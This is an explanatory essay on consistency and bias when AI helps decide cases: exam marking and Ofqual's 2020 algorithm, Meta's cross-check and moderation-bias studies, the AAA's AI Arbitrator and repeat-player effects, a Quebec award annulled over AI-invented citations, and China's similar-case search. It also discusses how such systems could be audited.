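On August 13, about 39% of A-level grades, which universities use for admission, came out below the teachers' predictions. Students in small classes, which were more common in private schools, kept some or all of the benefit of their teachers' generous predictions. Four days later the government abandoned the algorithm and let students have their teacher's prediction if it was higher. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose to 38%, compared with about 25% in 2019. Ofqual had been right that teachers' predictions were generous, and students with strict teachers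 were now at a disadvantage to those with lenient ones.

### Blind marking, double marking and appeals

Blind marking is easy to apply to AI, at almost no expense. It stops names, schools and job titles from affecting the result, but phrasing can still affect it. In the Indian experiment, blind marking could have restored at most 1.5 points to a lower-caste child's score, which could rise or fall by far more depending on which teacher graded the script.

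*Double marking* addresses that variation. At least two trained raters scored each of the 2006 and 2007 TOEFL essays that Gayed used, and a third scored an essay if the first two differed by more than a point. If two markers make independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging their marks reduces it to about 7. The second marker should be a person, because a second run of the same model reduces only its occasion noise, and a different model may share the first one's interpretation of the rubric, as 26 models did on the Thai bar exam.

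The order of marking matters too. Daniel Schwarcz, another co-author of the law exam study, told the ABA Journal that professors should grade first without AI and then use it to look for discrepancies. Graves, another grader in the article, lets the AI grade first. Schwarcz's order seems safer, because a professor who has already seen the model's mark may drift toward it, and agreement between the two marks is then weak evidence that either is right.

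Appeals carry over less well. Students whose marks are too high don't appeal, and a student who lost 0.3 points because of her phrasing can't tell that she did. An appeal also needs a decider who can depart from the original method. Under the original 2020 rules, English students could appeal through their school over wrong data, but they couldn't challenge their rank or the formula. If the data was already correct, rerunning the formula would have produced the same grade.

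Israel checks schools' marking without relying on students to complain. Its education ministry compares each school's own marks with the blind marks from the state exam, and a school that repeatedly shows large gaps can lose the right to award marks. An exam board could check an AI grader in a similar way. At every sitting, several people would blind-mark a random sample of scripts, and the board would compare the gaps between their marks and the AI's across groups of students, suspending the system if a gap persisted. Each exam would need its own sample, because deducting marks for Tariq's phrasing may be right in English but wrong in history.

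## Evidence from content moderation

Content moderators can't fix their standards in advance the way an exam board can fix its mark scheme, and unlike a history mark scheme, their standards can depend on who the person is. They also make far more decisions. In 2022 Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* points out that even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day.

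Posts are often only a few words long, so a model may have little to react to besides the name of a person or group. The rules also change. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board urged Meta to assess whether its new policies could have uneven effects around the world. If Meta removes a post in December and allows an identical one in February, both decisions may be right under the rules in force at the time. An auditor who replays old posts therefore has to apply the rules from the same period.

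The hardest problem is that the speaker's identity is sometimes relevant to the right decision. A gay man who calls himself "queer" is usually expressing pride, while a stranger who shouts the word at him is usually insulting him. Meta may also leave up a rule-breaking post by a head of state because the public needs to see it. Neither the speaker's sexuality nor their office matters when the post is spam. In the earlier notation, the same fact about a speaker belongs in x under one rule and in a under another, so redacting it from every post would remove evidence as well as a source of bias.

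### Cross-check

Meta's procedures treat the same post differently depending on who posted it. Under *cross-check*, which began in 2013, Meta normally removes a flagged post from an ordinary user at once, but leaves one from a listed user up while people review it again. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* put the number of listed users and entities at about 660,000 in October 2021. They included politicians, journalists, celebrities, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add a name to the list.

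The program became a scandal in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential 2019 internal review, according to which listed users "can violate our standards without any consequences".

The Oversight Board found in 2022 that a listed user's post could go through five reviews in total before Meta acted on it. The process stopped as soon as any reviewer found no violation. Suppose Anna is on the list, Tariq isn't, and both post the same harmless joke, which Meta's software flags by mistake. Tariq's post comes down. If Anna's gets three more reviews, and each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of noticing the mistake, hers has a 2.7% chance of coming down. The same procedure also protects posts that break the rules. If each of the three reviewers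 wrongly clears such a post 10% of the time, Anna's has a 27% chance of staying up.

Delay helped listed users too, because most people see a post while it is new and decisions took more than five days on average, and in one case 222 days. The footballer Neymar posted intimate images of someone without their consent, and the images drew 56 million views before Meta removed them. Listed users' posts were also guaranteed to reach specialists who could apply exceptions, such as the one for newsworthy posts, before Meta acted, but few other posts reached those specialists.

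Some of this is defensible, such as extra care for reporters, because wrongly silencing one in a war zone does more harm than wrongly removing a holiday photo. The Board accepted extra protection for speech that matters for human rights or the public. It objected that Meta had chosen many users for business reasons and hadn't shown that it tracked whether cross-check made decisions more accurate. Unlike holding elected office, spending heavily on advertising can't bear on whether a user's post is newsworthy.

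In late 2021 Meta added a second route, open to everyone, in which software ranks flagged posts by factors such as the chance of a mistake. Reviewers cleared 70 to 80% of the posts they reached this way. But they had to review the listed users' posts first, and Meta removed any ordinary user's post that nobody reached within a few days. Some ordinary users therefore lost posts that the software had ranked as likely mistakes.

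Meta agreed to adopt 11 of the Oversight Board's 32 recommendations on cross-check in full and 15 in part (Roth, *Facebook’s willing to reform its controversial cross-check program*). It refused to let users apply for the cross-check list, arguing in its published reply that people would game the process, and it still won't reveal who is on the list. The Board has since reported that Meta cleared its backlogs and cut a separate list of exemptions from enforcement by more than half. In March 2025, Meta asked the Board how to extend cross-check to more users (Turner, 2025, *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). One result was more investment in a system that sends posts back to several reviewers for a majority vote.

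The cross-check list still draws criticism, now for whom it leaves out. Prokerala's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Board asked why cross-check hadn't covered the accounts of the No Kings protest movement and President Lula, which Meta had wrongly restricted. Any list invites this complaint, and better first decisions would help everyone who isn't on it.

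An auditor who swapped names inside posts would not detect cross-check, because the account matters only after the software has judged the text. To detect it, the auditor would have to submit the same post from a listed account and an unlisted one and follow both to the final decision.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Early automated moderators penalized African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes the two best-known studies, both from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in the dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

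Part of the problem came from the people who labeled the training data. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Knowing a fact about the speaker made their judgments fairer here, contrary to the assumption behind blind marking that hiding such facts makes judgments fairer.

Classifiers of this kind are still in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that one widely used open model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. The number of posts this would wrongly remove depends on the score at which a platform acts. Ghimire built an interactive tool to show that a seemingly neutral threshold can turn a gap in scores into discrimination.

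Reclaimed slurs are a more demanding test, because the same word can be an insult or a sign of solidarity. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave eight AI systems 300 posts containing one of three slurs, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of people from the communities concerned. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

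Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the n-word, the best system reached only 0.04. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers built it to screen chatbot requests rather than social media posts. Most of the systems date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

The human verdicts are also an unreliable standard. An earlier paper, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), described how 21 community members had labeled these posts. On a similar scale, their agreement with one another was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The AI systems did worst on the slur that people disagreed about most, so some of their low scores may come from the lack of a settled answer.

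The annotators also said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author didn't. Scores from Perspective API, an older moderation tool from Google, were mostly closer to the answers that assumed an outsider, except for the b-word. The tool received only the text, but its scores in effect treated the typical author as an outsider. Any moderator that doesn't know who wrote a post has to make some guess about the author.

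Adding an instruction doesn't supply the missing context. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model became more lenient toward both but little better at telling them apart.

### The same sentence about a different group

Moderators can also treat the *targets* of speech unequally. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, took 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, and completed each with seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. For each of four current models they calculated

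excess misses for women = share of hateful sentences missed about women − average share missed about the other six groups

Random errors should affect all seven groups about equally, so they tend to cancel out.

| Model | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group | Excess misses for women |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
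| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | None detected |

All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, so a platform that checked only accuracy would have approved every one.

Hy4 tended to classify hatred of women as a personal dispute. It classified "women like you" as aimed at one individual, but the same phrase about trans people as abuse of a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates it missed. The group named could be evidence of what the speaker means if people say "I can't stand women like you" in personal arguments more often than they say the same of other groups. But that would not justify missing "Women are just so sickening", which is not aimed at one individual.

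Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. It also made one model miss more hatred of immigrants, whom the definition didn't mention. An operator who rewrites a policy to fix the results for one group therefore has to retest the results for other groups.

For harmless sentences, most differences between groups disappeared once Wang and Song compared identical templates. The raw gaps arose because the benchmark included reclaimed slurs for only some groups. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used a statistical model instead of swaps and also found that language models' thresholds for calling a comment hateful varied with its target.

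There is less evidence on whether models treat political sides alike. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models left-wing and right-wing personas. The personas barely changed the models' overall accuracy but changed how readily they called content harmful. The models also tended to play down harm in attacks on the side opposing their persona. The experiment varied the moderator's politics, not the speaker's, so to test the claim that Meta favored Flávio Bolsonaro over Lula, an auditor would have to submit the same advertisements under each candidate's name.

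### Equally accurate models that disagree

Whether a classifier labels a post toxic can also depend on the random seed used in training. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the seed. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a leading public model. For 34.2% of test posts, at least two of the 35 gave opposite results. The same was true of 23.9% of posts for 16 versions of a second classifier.

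Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. The comparison is exaggerated, because a single dissenting version is enough to count a post as disputed, and adding versions can only raise the figure. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of posts, roughly the share of verdicts that would change if a platform retrained its classifier. On a typical disputed post, about 30 versions reached one verdict and five reached the other.

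The test posts were also hard. Several of the datasets were built to challenge classifiers, and the leading public model was right only 58% of the time on one of them. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since the versions sometimes disagreed on posts that human annotators had judged unanimously. Disagreement also varied by the group attacked. In the first set of versions, it affected about 35% of posts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of those attacking women or men.

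To find the disputed posts, a platform has to train several versions of the model, because rerunning one deployed version doesn't reveal these disagreements. It can then send the posts on which the versions disagree to a person.

### Precedent by matching

Moderation has its own form of precedent. When a reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, Meta can store a digital fingerprint of it and remove copies automatically. Meta's open-source program PDQ turns each image into a 256-bit fingerprint, and operators commonly treat two images as the same if their fingerprints differ by at most 31 bits. This tolerance catches resized or slightly cropped copies.

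Image matching treats like cases alike efficiently, even when the first decision was wrong. Robertson's *The Meta Oversight Board says Facebook's automated image takedowns are broken* reports on a political cartoon from Colombia that criticized police violence. A reviewer mistakenly added it to Meta's bank of banned images, and the matching software then removed it from many accounts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but each win restored only one post, and Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board. The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked images when many appeals against their removal succeed.

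The Board's own decisions also work as precedents, and under its charter they are highly persuasive in similar cases. Each decision binds Meta on the post in question. If Meta finds "identical content with parallel context" elsewhere, the charter requires it to consider whether applying the decision there is technically and operationally feasible. This duty is weaker than a lower court's duty to follow a higher court.

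Software can check whether content is identical much more easily than whether the contexts are similar. Suppose Anna shares a terrorist group's poster to condemn it, and Tariq shares it to recruit members. The posters' fingerprints match, but the rule may allow her post and forbid his. Someone can also crop or mirror a banned image until its fingerprint differs by more than 31 bits and no longer matches, although viewers would still recognize the image. Replacing "never" with "now" in an image's caption may reverse its meaning while barely changing the fingerprint.

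These failures occur because PDQ measures how different two images look, while the rule depends on what the posts say and do. No tolerance setting can therefore be right for both kinds of case. A language model can read the caption and the surrounding post, but it judges each case afresh, so its verdicts are subject to all the variation described above.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users rights against platforms that they lack under the American doctrines. A platform must enforce its terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and take users' fundamental rights into account. Giving heavy advertisers priority seems hard to reconcile with "objective" enforcement. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must tell the user why, which rule it applied, and whether it used automation.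 It must also publish indicators of its automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate.

EU law requires all but the smallest platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, including users who reported a post that the platform left up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms can't fully automate them, so an appeal considered only by a second AI system would be illegal. But "supervise" could still cover a person who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour.

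A user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. These bodies can't impose their decisions, but platforms must deal with them in good faith and pay the fees if the user wins. The European Commission has reported that, in the disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok decisions that these bodies closed in the first half of 2025, they overturned the platform's decision roughly half the time.

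An appeals body can reverse half the decisions it reviews even when a platform gets few decisions wrong, because wronged users may be more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 5% of them by mistake. If 20% of the wronged users appeal and 1% of the others do, there are 10,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones. A body that decides every appeal correctly will reverse 51% of the appealed removals, about ten times the true error rate.

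If speakers of Tariq's dialect rarely appeal, just as few of them filed refund claims, reversals will instead understate the mistakes against them. Comparing reversal rates between groups doesn't correct this, since a group whose members appeal only in the clearest cases will have a high rate even if the platform treats it well. To estimate real error rates, the platform would need to check a random sample of decisions, like the exam board's, including decisions to leave posts up. But if a post's meaning depends on who wrote it, the people checking it would need to know the author.

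## Evidence from arbitration and courts that use AI

Outsiders can check much less in arbitration than in content moderation. The parties agree to have a private arbitrator make a binding decision instead of a court, and the result usually stays confidential. In disputes with consumers and employees, the company normally writes the agreement before any dispute arises. It may also have dozens of cases while the other side has one. Researchers have found that companies in this position do better. AI arbitration could remove some causes of this advantage and strengthen others.

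### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

For the two-party, documents-only construction cases that the tool handles so far, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and the association's website set out these main steps:

1. The claimant files a claim and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to respond, and can refuse the AI process.
2. Each side submits its arguments and evidence. The AI summarizes them, and both sides can correct the summaries.
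3. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster.
4. The AI analyzes the key issues, with feedback from the arbitrator, and drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the award. It is normally due five business days after the parties' deadline for commenting on the summaries.

The American Arbitration Association says on its website that only the human decides, but its rules have both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. Both descriptions can be accurate if arbitrators really reconsider each case. The parties can't tell whether this happens, because they never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft. Once they have the award, they can ask the arbitrator to correct only clerical and calculation errors.

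The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) says the association trained the tool on its past construction awards and refined it with examples labeled by experts. The results on the association's website concern speed and cost: cases finish 20 to 25% faster and cost 35 to 45% less. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same figures three weeks before the tool became available, so those earlier figures could only have come from testing. A party would also want to know how often two runs on the same file produce the same award, and whether changing a company's name alters it.

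The association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Those are the disputes in which one side is most likely to arbitrate regularly.

### Companies that keep coming back

The *repeat-player effect* is the tendency of parties who arbitrate often to do better than those who arbitrate once. *Employment Arbitration* (Amsler, 1997) looked for it in 270 awards from 1993 and 1994. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) used 1,213 awards from across the country between 2003 and 2007. These awards came from the American Arbitration Association's filings under a California law that requires arbitration providers to publish the employer, the arbitrator and the amount awarded in each case.

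| Employer | Employee won | Average award, counting losses as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Had one case | 31.6% | $40,546 |
| Had several cases, none of the others before this arbitrator | 18.6% | $19,146 |
| Had more than one case before this arbitrator | 12.0% | $7,451 |

The difference in win rates between the last two rows is statistically significant, but the difference in average awards isn't. Social Science Space (2016) reported that Colvin and Mark Gough later found both effects again in 2,802 awards made over 11 years.

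Neither effect proves that arbitrators are biased. Large employers may have better lawyers, know the procedure better, or treat their staff more fairly. They may also settle the strongest claims before arbitration. Suppose two employers each face 100 claims, 40 strong and 60 weak, and arbitrators uphold 60% of strong claims and 5% of weak ones. The first employer lets every claim go to arbitration, and its employees win 27% of them. The second settles 25 of the strong claims first, and its employees win only 16% of the remaining 75, although the arbitrators treated both employers identically.

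The lower win rate before a familiar arbitrator looks more suspicious. Arbitrators may favor an employer in the hope of more work, and the employer paid the whole arbitration fee, apart from a small filing charge, in 97% of the cases that ended in an award. Or employers may learn which arbitrators favor them and choose them again. But an employer with 200 cases is much more likely to meet the same arbitrator twice than one with two cases, so part of this gap may again reflect size.

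If experience were the main cause of the repeat player effect, a company's results should improve as it arbitrates more. Andrea Chandrasekher and David Horton tested this on 4,570 consumer awards. They concluded that the advantage fits lasting characteristics of the companies better than accumulated experience (abstract in Public Citizen's *Chanrasekhar & Horton paper examines the source of the repeat player effect*). However, a company that had learned all it could before the data began would show the same pattern.

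### Choosing the arbitrator

The best evidence that the choice of arbitrator matters comes from disputes between investors and their brokers. The industry's regulator, FINRA, sends both sides the same randomly generated list of arbitrators, and each side strikes some of the names. Suppose a list has three arbitrators, who would award 60%, 50% and 40% of what the investor claims, and each side strikes one. The broker strikes the most generous. An investor who knows the arbitrators strikes the least generous and gets 50%, while one who doesn't know them strikes one of the remaining two at random and gets 45% on average.

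In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) studied about 5,000 such disputes. Arbitrators who leaned toward the industry were 50% more likely to be chosen than those who leaned toward consumers. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded $33,600 less in a typical case. Where the researchers had the full list of arbitrators available for a dispute, they compared arbitrators on the same list, so differences between cases can't explain why industry-friendly arbitrators were chosen more often. The firms' advantage grew with experience and shrank when the customer's lawyer specialized in arbitration.

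Arbitrators in this system earn money only when the parties select them, which gives all of them a reason to lean toward the side that knows their record. Using an economic model of this competition, Egan and colleagues estimate that taking the choice away from both sides would raise awards by an average of $60,000. About 60% of the increase would come from firms no longer being able to use their skill at striking names, and 40% from arbitrators no longer competing to please firms. Doubling arbitrators' pay would lower awards by $45,000, because being selected would be worth more to them. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, unlike the direct comparison of which arbitrators were chosen.

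### What an AI arbitrator would change

A model earns no fees, and a broker can't strike its less favorable copies from a list. The association's software also chooses the human arbitrator, which resembles the reform that Egan and colleagues found would help consumers. But the rules weaken this protection. If a party objects to an arbitrator for reasons such as bias, the rules state that the association "will remove" that person, and they don't require anyone to decide whether the objection is justified. A company that keeps records on arbitrators could use objections to strike the ones it considers unfavorable. The rules also give no criteria for the software's choice. If it favored arbitrators who finish quickly, those who wanted more work would have a reason to approve drafts without reading them.

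Companies could also choose between AI services instead of between arbitrators. Suppose three providers offer models that would award customers 50%, 48% and 45% of their claims on average. A company that tests all three on its old disputes will name the third in its contracts, and the other providers will lose business unless they lower their awards too. In the economic model, an arbitrator's own sense of fairness limits how far this goes. Reputation and the law restrain a provider, but a single change to its model's instructions would bias every case at once.

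For now, both sides have to agree to use the AI Arbitrator. But as Quinn Emanuel points out, they can agree in advance, and a consumer may do that by accepting standard terms without reading them. Consumers have sued the association in Arizona, accusing it of monopolizing consumer arbitration. The association asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the consumers were trying to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into, according to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*.

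Parties with more money and experience would keep their advantages, and experience could become more valuable. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched the Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to give one party a simulated decision before it files. A contractor with fifty disputes a year can learn which arguments work and use them in the next case. A homeowner can use the simulator too, but has only one case to use it for. Studying any one human arbitrator is less useful because human arbitrators differ from one another.

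A model can also learn the effect from old awards. If employees usually lose to a particular large employer because it settles the strong claims, the employer's name predicts the result in the training data. The model could then count the name against an employee whose claim is strong. A party swap that replaced the employer with an unknown firm could detect this.

### Better lawyers and better writing

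Wealthier parties can pay for better submissions, and some of the resulting advantage is legitimate. Suppose Anna's lawyer obtains a courier's record showing that her laptop was already cracked on delivery, and Tariq never thinks to ask for one. Anna then has better evidence, and a decider limited to what the parties submit should give it weight. But if both submit such a record and Anna's lawyer only describes it more elegantly, or at three times the length, that difference is as irrelevant as her name.

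Legal arguments are harder to classify. A shop's adjudicator that knows the refund rule can apply an exception whether or not Tariq mentions it, so his silence should not count against him. Under the association's rules, however, the AI and the human arbitrator consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. A party who overlooks a good argument may therefore lose even if both follow the procedure correctly.

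Employees with lawyers won 22.9% of their cases in Colvin's data, and those without lawyers won 18.3%. When the employer had appeared before the same arbitrator more than once, the figures were 14.7% and 8.0%. Lawyers prefer cases they expect to win, so these gaps don't measure the effect of good writing.

Models have given lower marks to essays in informal language even when told to ignore style, and have preferred AI-written product descriptions to human ones. Neither result comes from a legal dispute, but both are reasons to test whether writing style sways AI arbitrators. An auditor could rewrite the plainer submission in closed cases to match the style of the more polished one, without adding facts or arguments. The auditor could also pad one side's submission to test the effect of length. The auditor would then compare the changes in outcome with those that trivial edits produce.

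The order of submissions needs a separate test, because under the association's timetable the claimant files first, the respondent answers, and the claimant then replies. Suppose a model finds for claimants in 55% of cases when their text comes last and 47% when it comes first. The timetable would then favor claimants in every dispute, and swapping the parties' names would never reveal this bias.

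Having the AI summarize both sides in one format may remove some of the polish. It also creates the new task of noticing when a summary omits an important point, which lawyers do better.

### Who has to make the decision

On April 22, 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitration award that had rejected a claim against a public health authority, because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. This seems to be the first time a state court has annulled an award drafted by AI, according to *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* on Kluwer Arbitration Blog. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the arbitrator's analysis cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award, none of which existed, and a real decision that didn't support his point.

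The court held that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" by basing his reasoning on invented sources (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026). It relied on the maxim that whoever decides must hear. Barry Sookman (2026), a lawyer, explains that parties who select an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* stresses that using AI was not in itself the reason for annulment. The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator (Law360, *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision*, 2026).

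The invented cases revealed this arbitrator's reliance on AI. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance without such errors. A more accurate model would make fewer of them, so an arbitrator could delegate just as much and be harder to catch. Counting edits isn't a reliable test either, because an arbitrator who reads a good draft carefully may leave it unchanged. A provider could instead test arbitrators on closed cases, mixing a few deliberately wrong drafts with correct ones. If they signed eight out of ten wrong drafts, the AI would in effect be deciding the cases.

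The association's parties consent to a preliminary decision by AI on the understanding that a human will review it. The association could cite this consent to distinguish its process, but an arbitrator who signed the decision without reading it would still break the agreement.

India's Supreme Court also wants humans to decide cases. On June 3, 2026, it issued 57 draft regulations on AI in courts. They would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and hold only the human decision-maker accountable, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*. In a July 2 judgment, the Court condemned two company-law tribunals for treating material invented by AI as precedent, and permitted AI only "in aid of adjudication".

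The draft covers courts and has very little on how lawyers use AI. In their blog post, Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma argue that arbitration shouldn't copy it wholesale, because lawyers, arbitrators and institutions use AI for different purposes. They also ask where assistance ends and adjudication begins. In a 2025 survey they cite, 77% of respondents were comfortable with AI calculating damages, costs and interest, and 66% supported its use to summarize submissions. A summary, which is the first thing the AI Arbitrator produces, can influence the result by leaving something out.

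Keeping a human in charge makes someone answerable to Tariq, but doesn't ensure that he is treated like Anna. A judge can read every page and decide the case personally, and still let a dislike of Tariq affect the decision. If arbitrators take their duty seriously, different arbitrators will change different drafts, which brings back some of the noise that a single model would have removed.

### China's search for similar cases

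Chinese judges use software to find earlier cases that a new decision should match. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court, in effect since July 31, 2020, requires a search in certain situations, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020). These include cases that senior judges are due to discuss and cases where the legal rules are unclear, China Daily's *SPC issues guidance on case retrieval for consistency in legal decisions* (2020) reports.

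Judges look first at *guiding cases*, which the Supreme People's Court selects for lower courts to follow. They then look at that court's other decisions, then those of the province's high court, and then those of the court above and their own court. The judge must discuss the results of this search with colleagues or write a report on them, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2020). Only guiding cases are binding in practice, and the rest are for reference, according to another firm, Han Kun. If a party relies on a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court follows it and why, according to Mondaq.

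This duty resembles the common-law duty to follow or distinguish a precedent, but it may have a different purpose. In an exchange on the Supreme People's Court Monitor, Yuan Ye argues that the court mainly wants internal administrative consistency. A report written for colleagues serves that aim, but reasons in the judgment are more useful to a losing party.

The guidance treats cases as similar when they resemble each other in their basic facts, disputed issues and legal questions. Judges can search by keyword, but software can also rank cases by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. A standard measure is *cosine similarity*:

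similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in list a. The courts' own systems may be more elaborate, but a simple version shows the difficulty. Suppose software counts the words "cracked", "courier" and "late" in three refund claims:

| Buyer | Counts | Similarity to Anna's claim |
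|---|---|---|
| Anna, who complained in time | 4, 3, 0 | 1.00 |
| Tariq, who complained late | 4, 3, 1 | 0.98 |
| Carla, who complained in time | 4, 0, 0 | 0.80 |

The software ranks Tariq's claim as closer to Anna's than Carla's is, although Carla's claim is the one like Anna's under the refund rule. Designers can give more weight to legally important words, but they then have to decide which differences matter, as they did when choosing the distance d for individual fairness.

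Yang (2021), in *Yang Wanming's speech at the Fourth China-Singapore Legal and Judicial Roundtable*, listed automatic notices of similar cases and "early warning of judgment deviation" among the court's measures. A warning system needs a normal range as well as a set of similar cases. Suppose sentences in similar theft cases average 30 months with a standard deviation of 6, and the system flags any draft more than two standard deviations from the average. The upper limit is then 42 months, so a 41-month sentence wouldn't trigger a warning. If judges trim their sentences to avoid warnings and the standard deviation falls to 5, the limit drops to 40 months and the same sentence would be flagged.

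Such a system can reduce noise while preserving the effect of a party's irrelevant traits. If courts have long given migrants harsher sentences than local residents, and the search compares migrants mainly with other migrants, another harsh sentence will look normal. The system could instead warn a judge who gives a migrant the same sentence as a local resident.

Ferrari and colleagues describe a Chinese "Same Type Case Reference" system that finds and analyzes similar cases and also drafts judgments. It is an AI adjudicator if judges routinely adopt its drafts.

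### What an outsider could check today

The association keeps its cases confidential, and parties who use the AI rules agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses. A party can buy copies of documents from its own case, except those the association considers privileged or confidential. Lawyers with many clients could pool these documents, but they would still not have the AI's drafts.

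California's disclosures would become useful if the tool were used in consumer and employment cases. Researchers could compare companies' win rates before and after its introduction if they knew which awards were made with it. The published data leave out the arbitrator's reasoning, so a change in win rates could still be due to a change in the claims.

The Resolution Simulator may offer the most direct test. If its terms allow it, a user could submit the same invented dispute many times, then change only a company's name or the style of the argument. This would test how the AI reasons from one side's submissions, but not how it reasons in a contested case or how the human review works.

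In China, researchers can compare published judgments, but they would need the courts' internal records to learn which drafts triggered warnings and what the judges changed in response.

Providers could reveal much more without identifying anyone. The association could publish the AI's noise floor and the results of party swaps on closed cases. It could also report how often arbitrators reversed the AI's preliminary decision and how many of the deliberately wrong drafts they caught.
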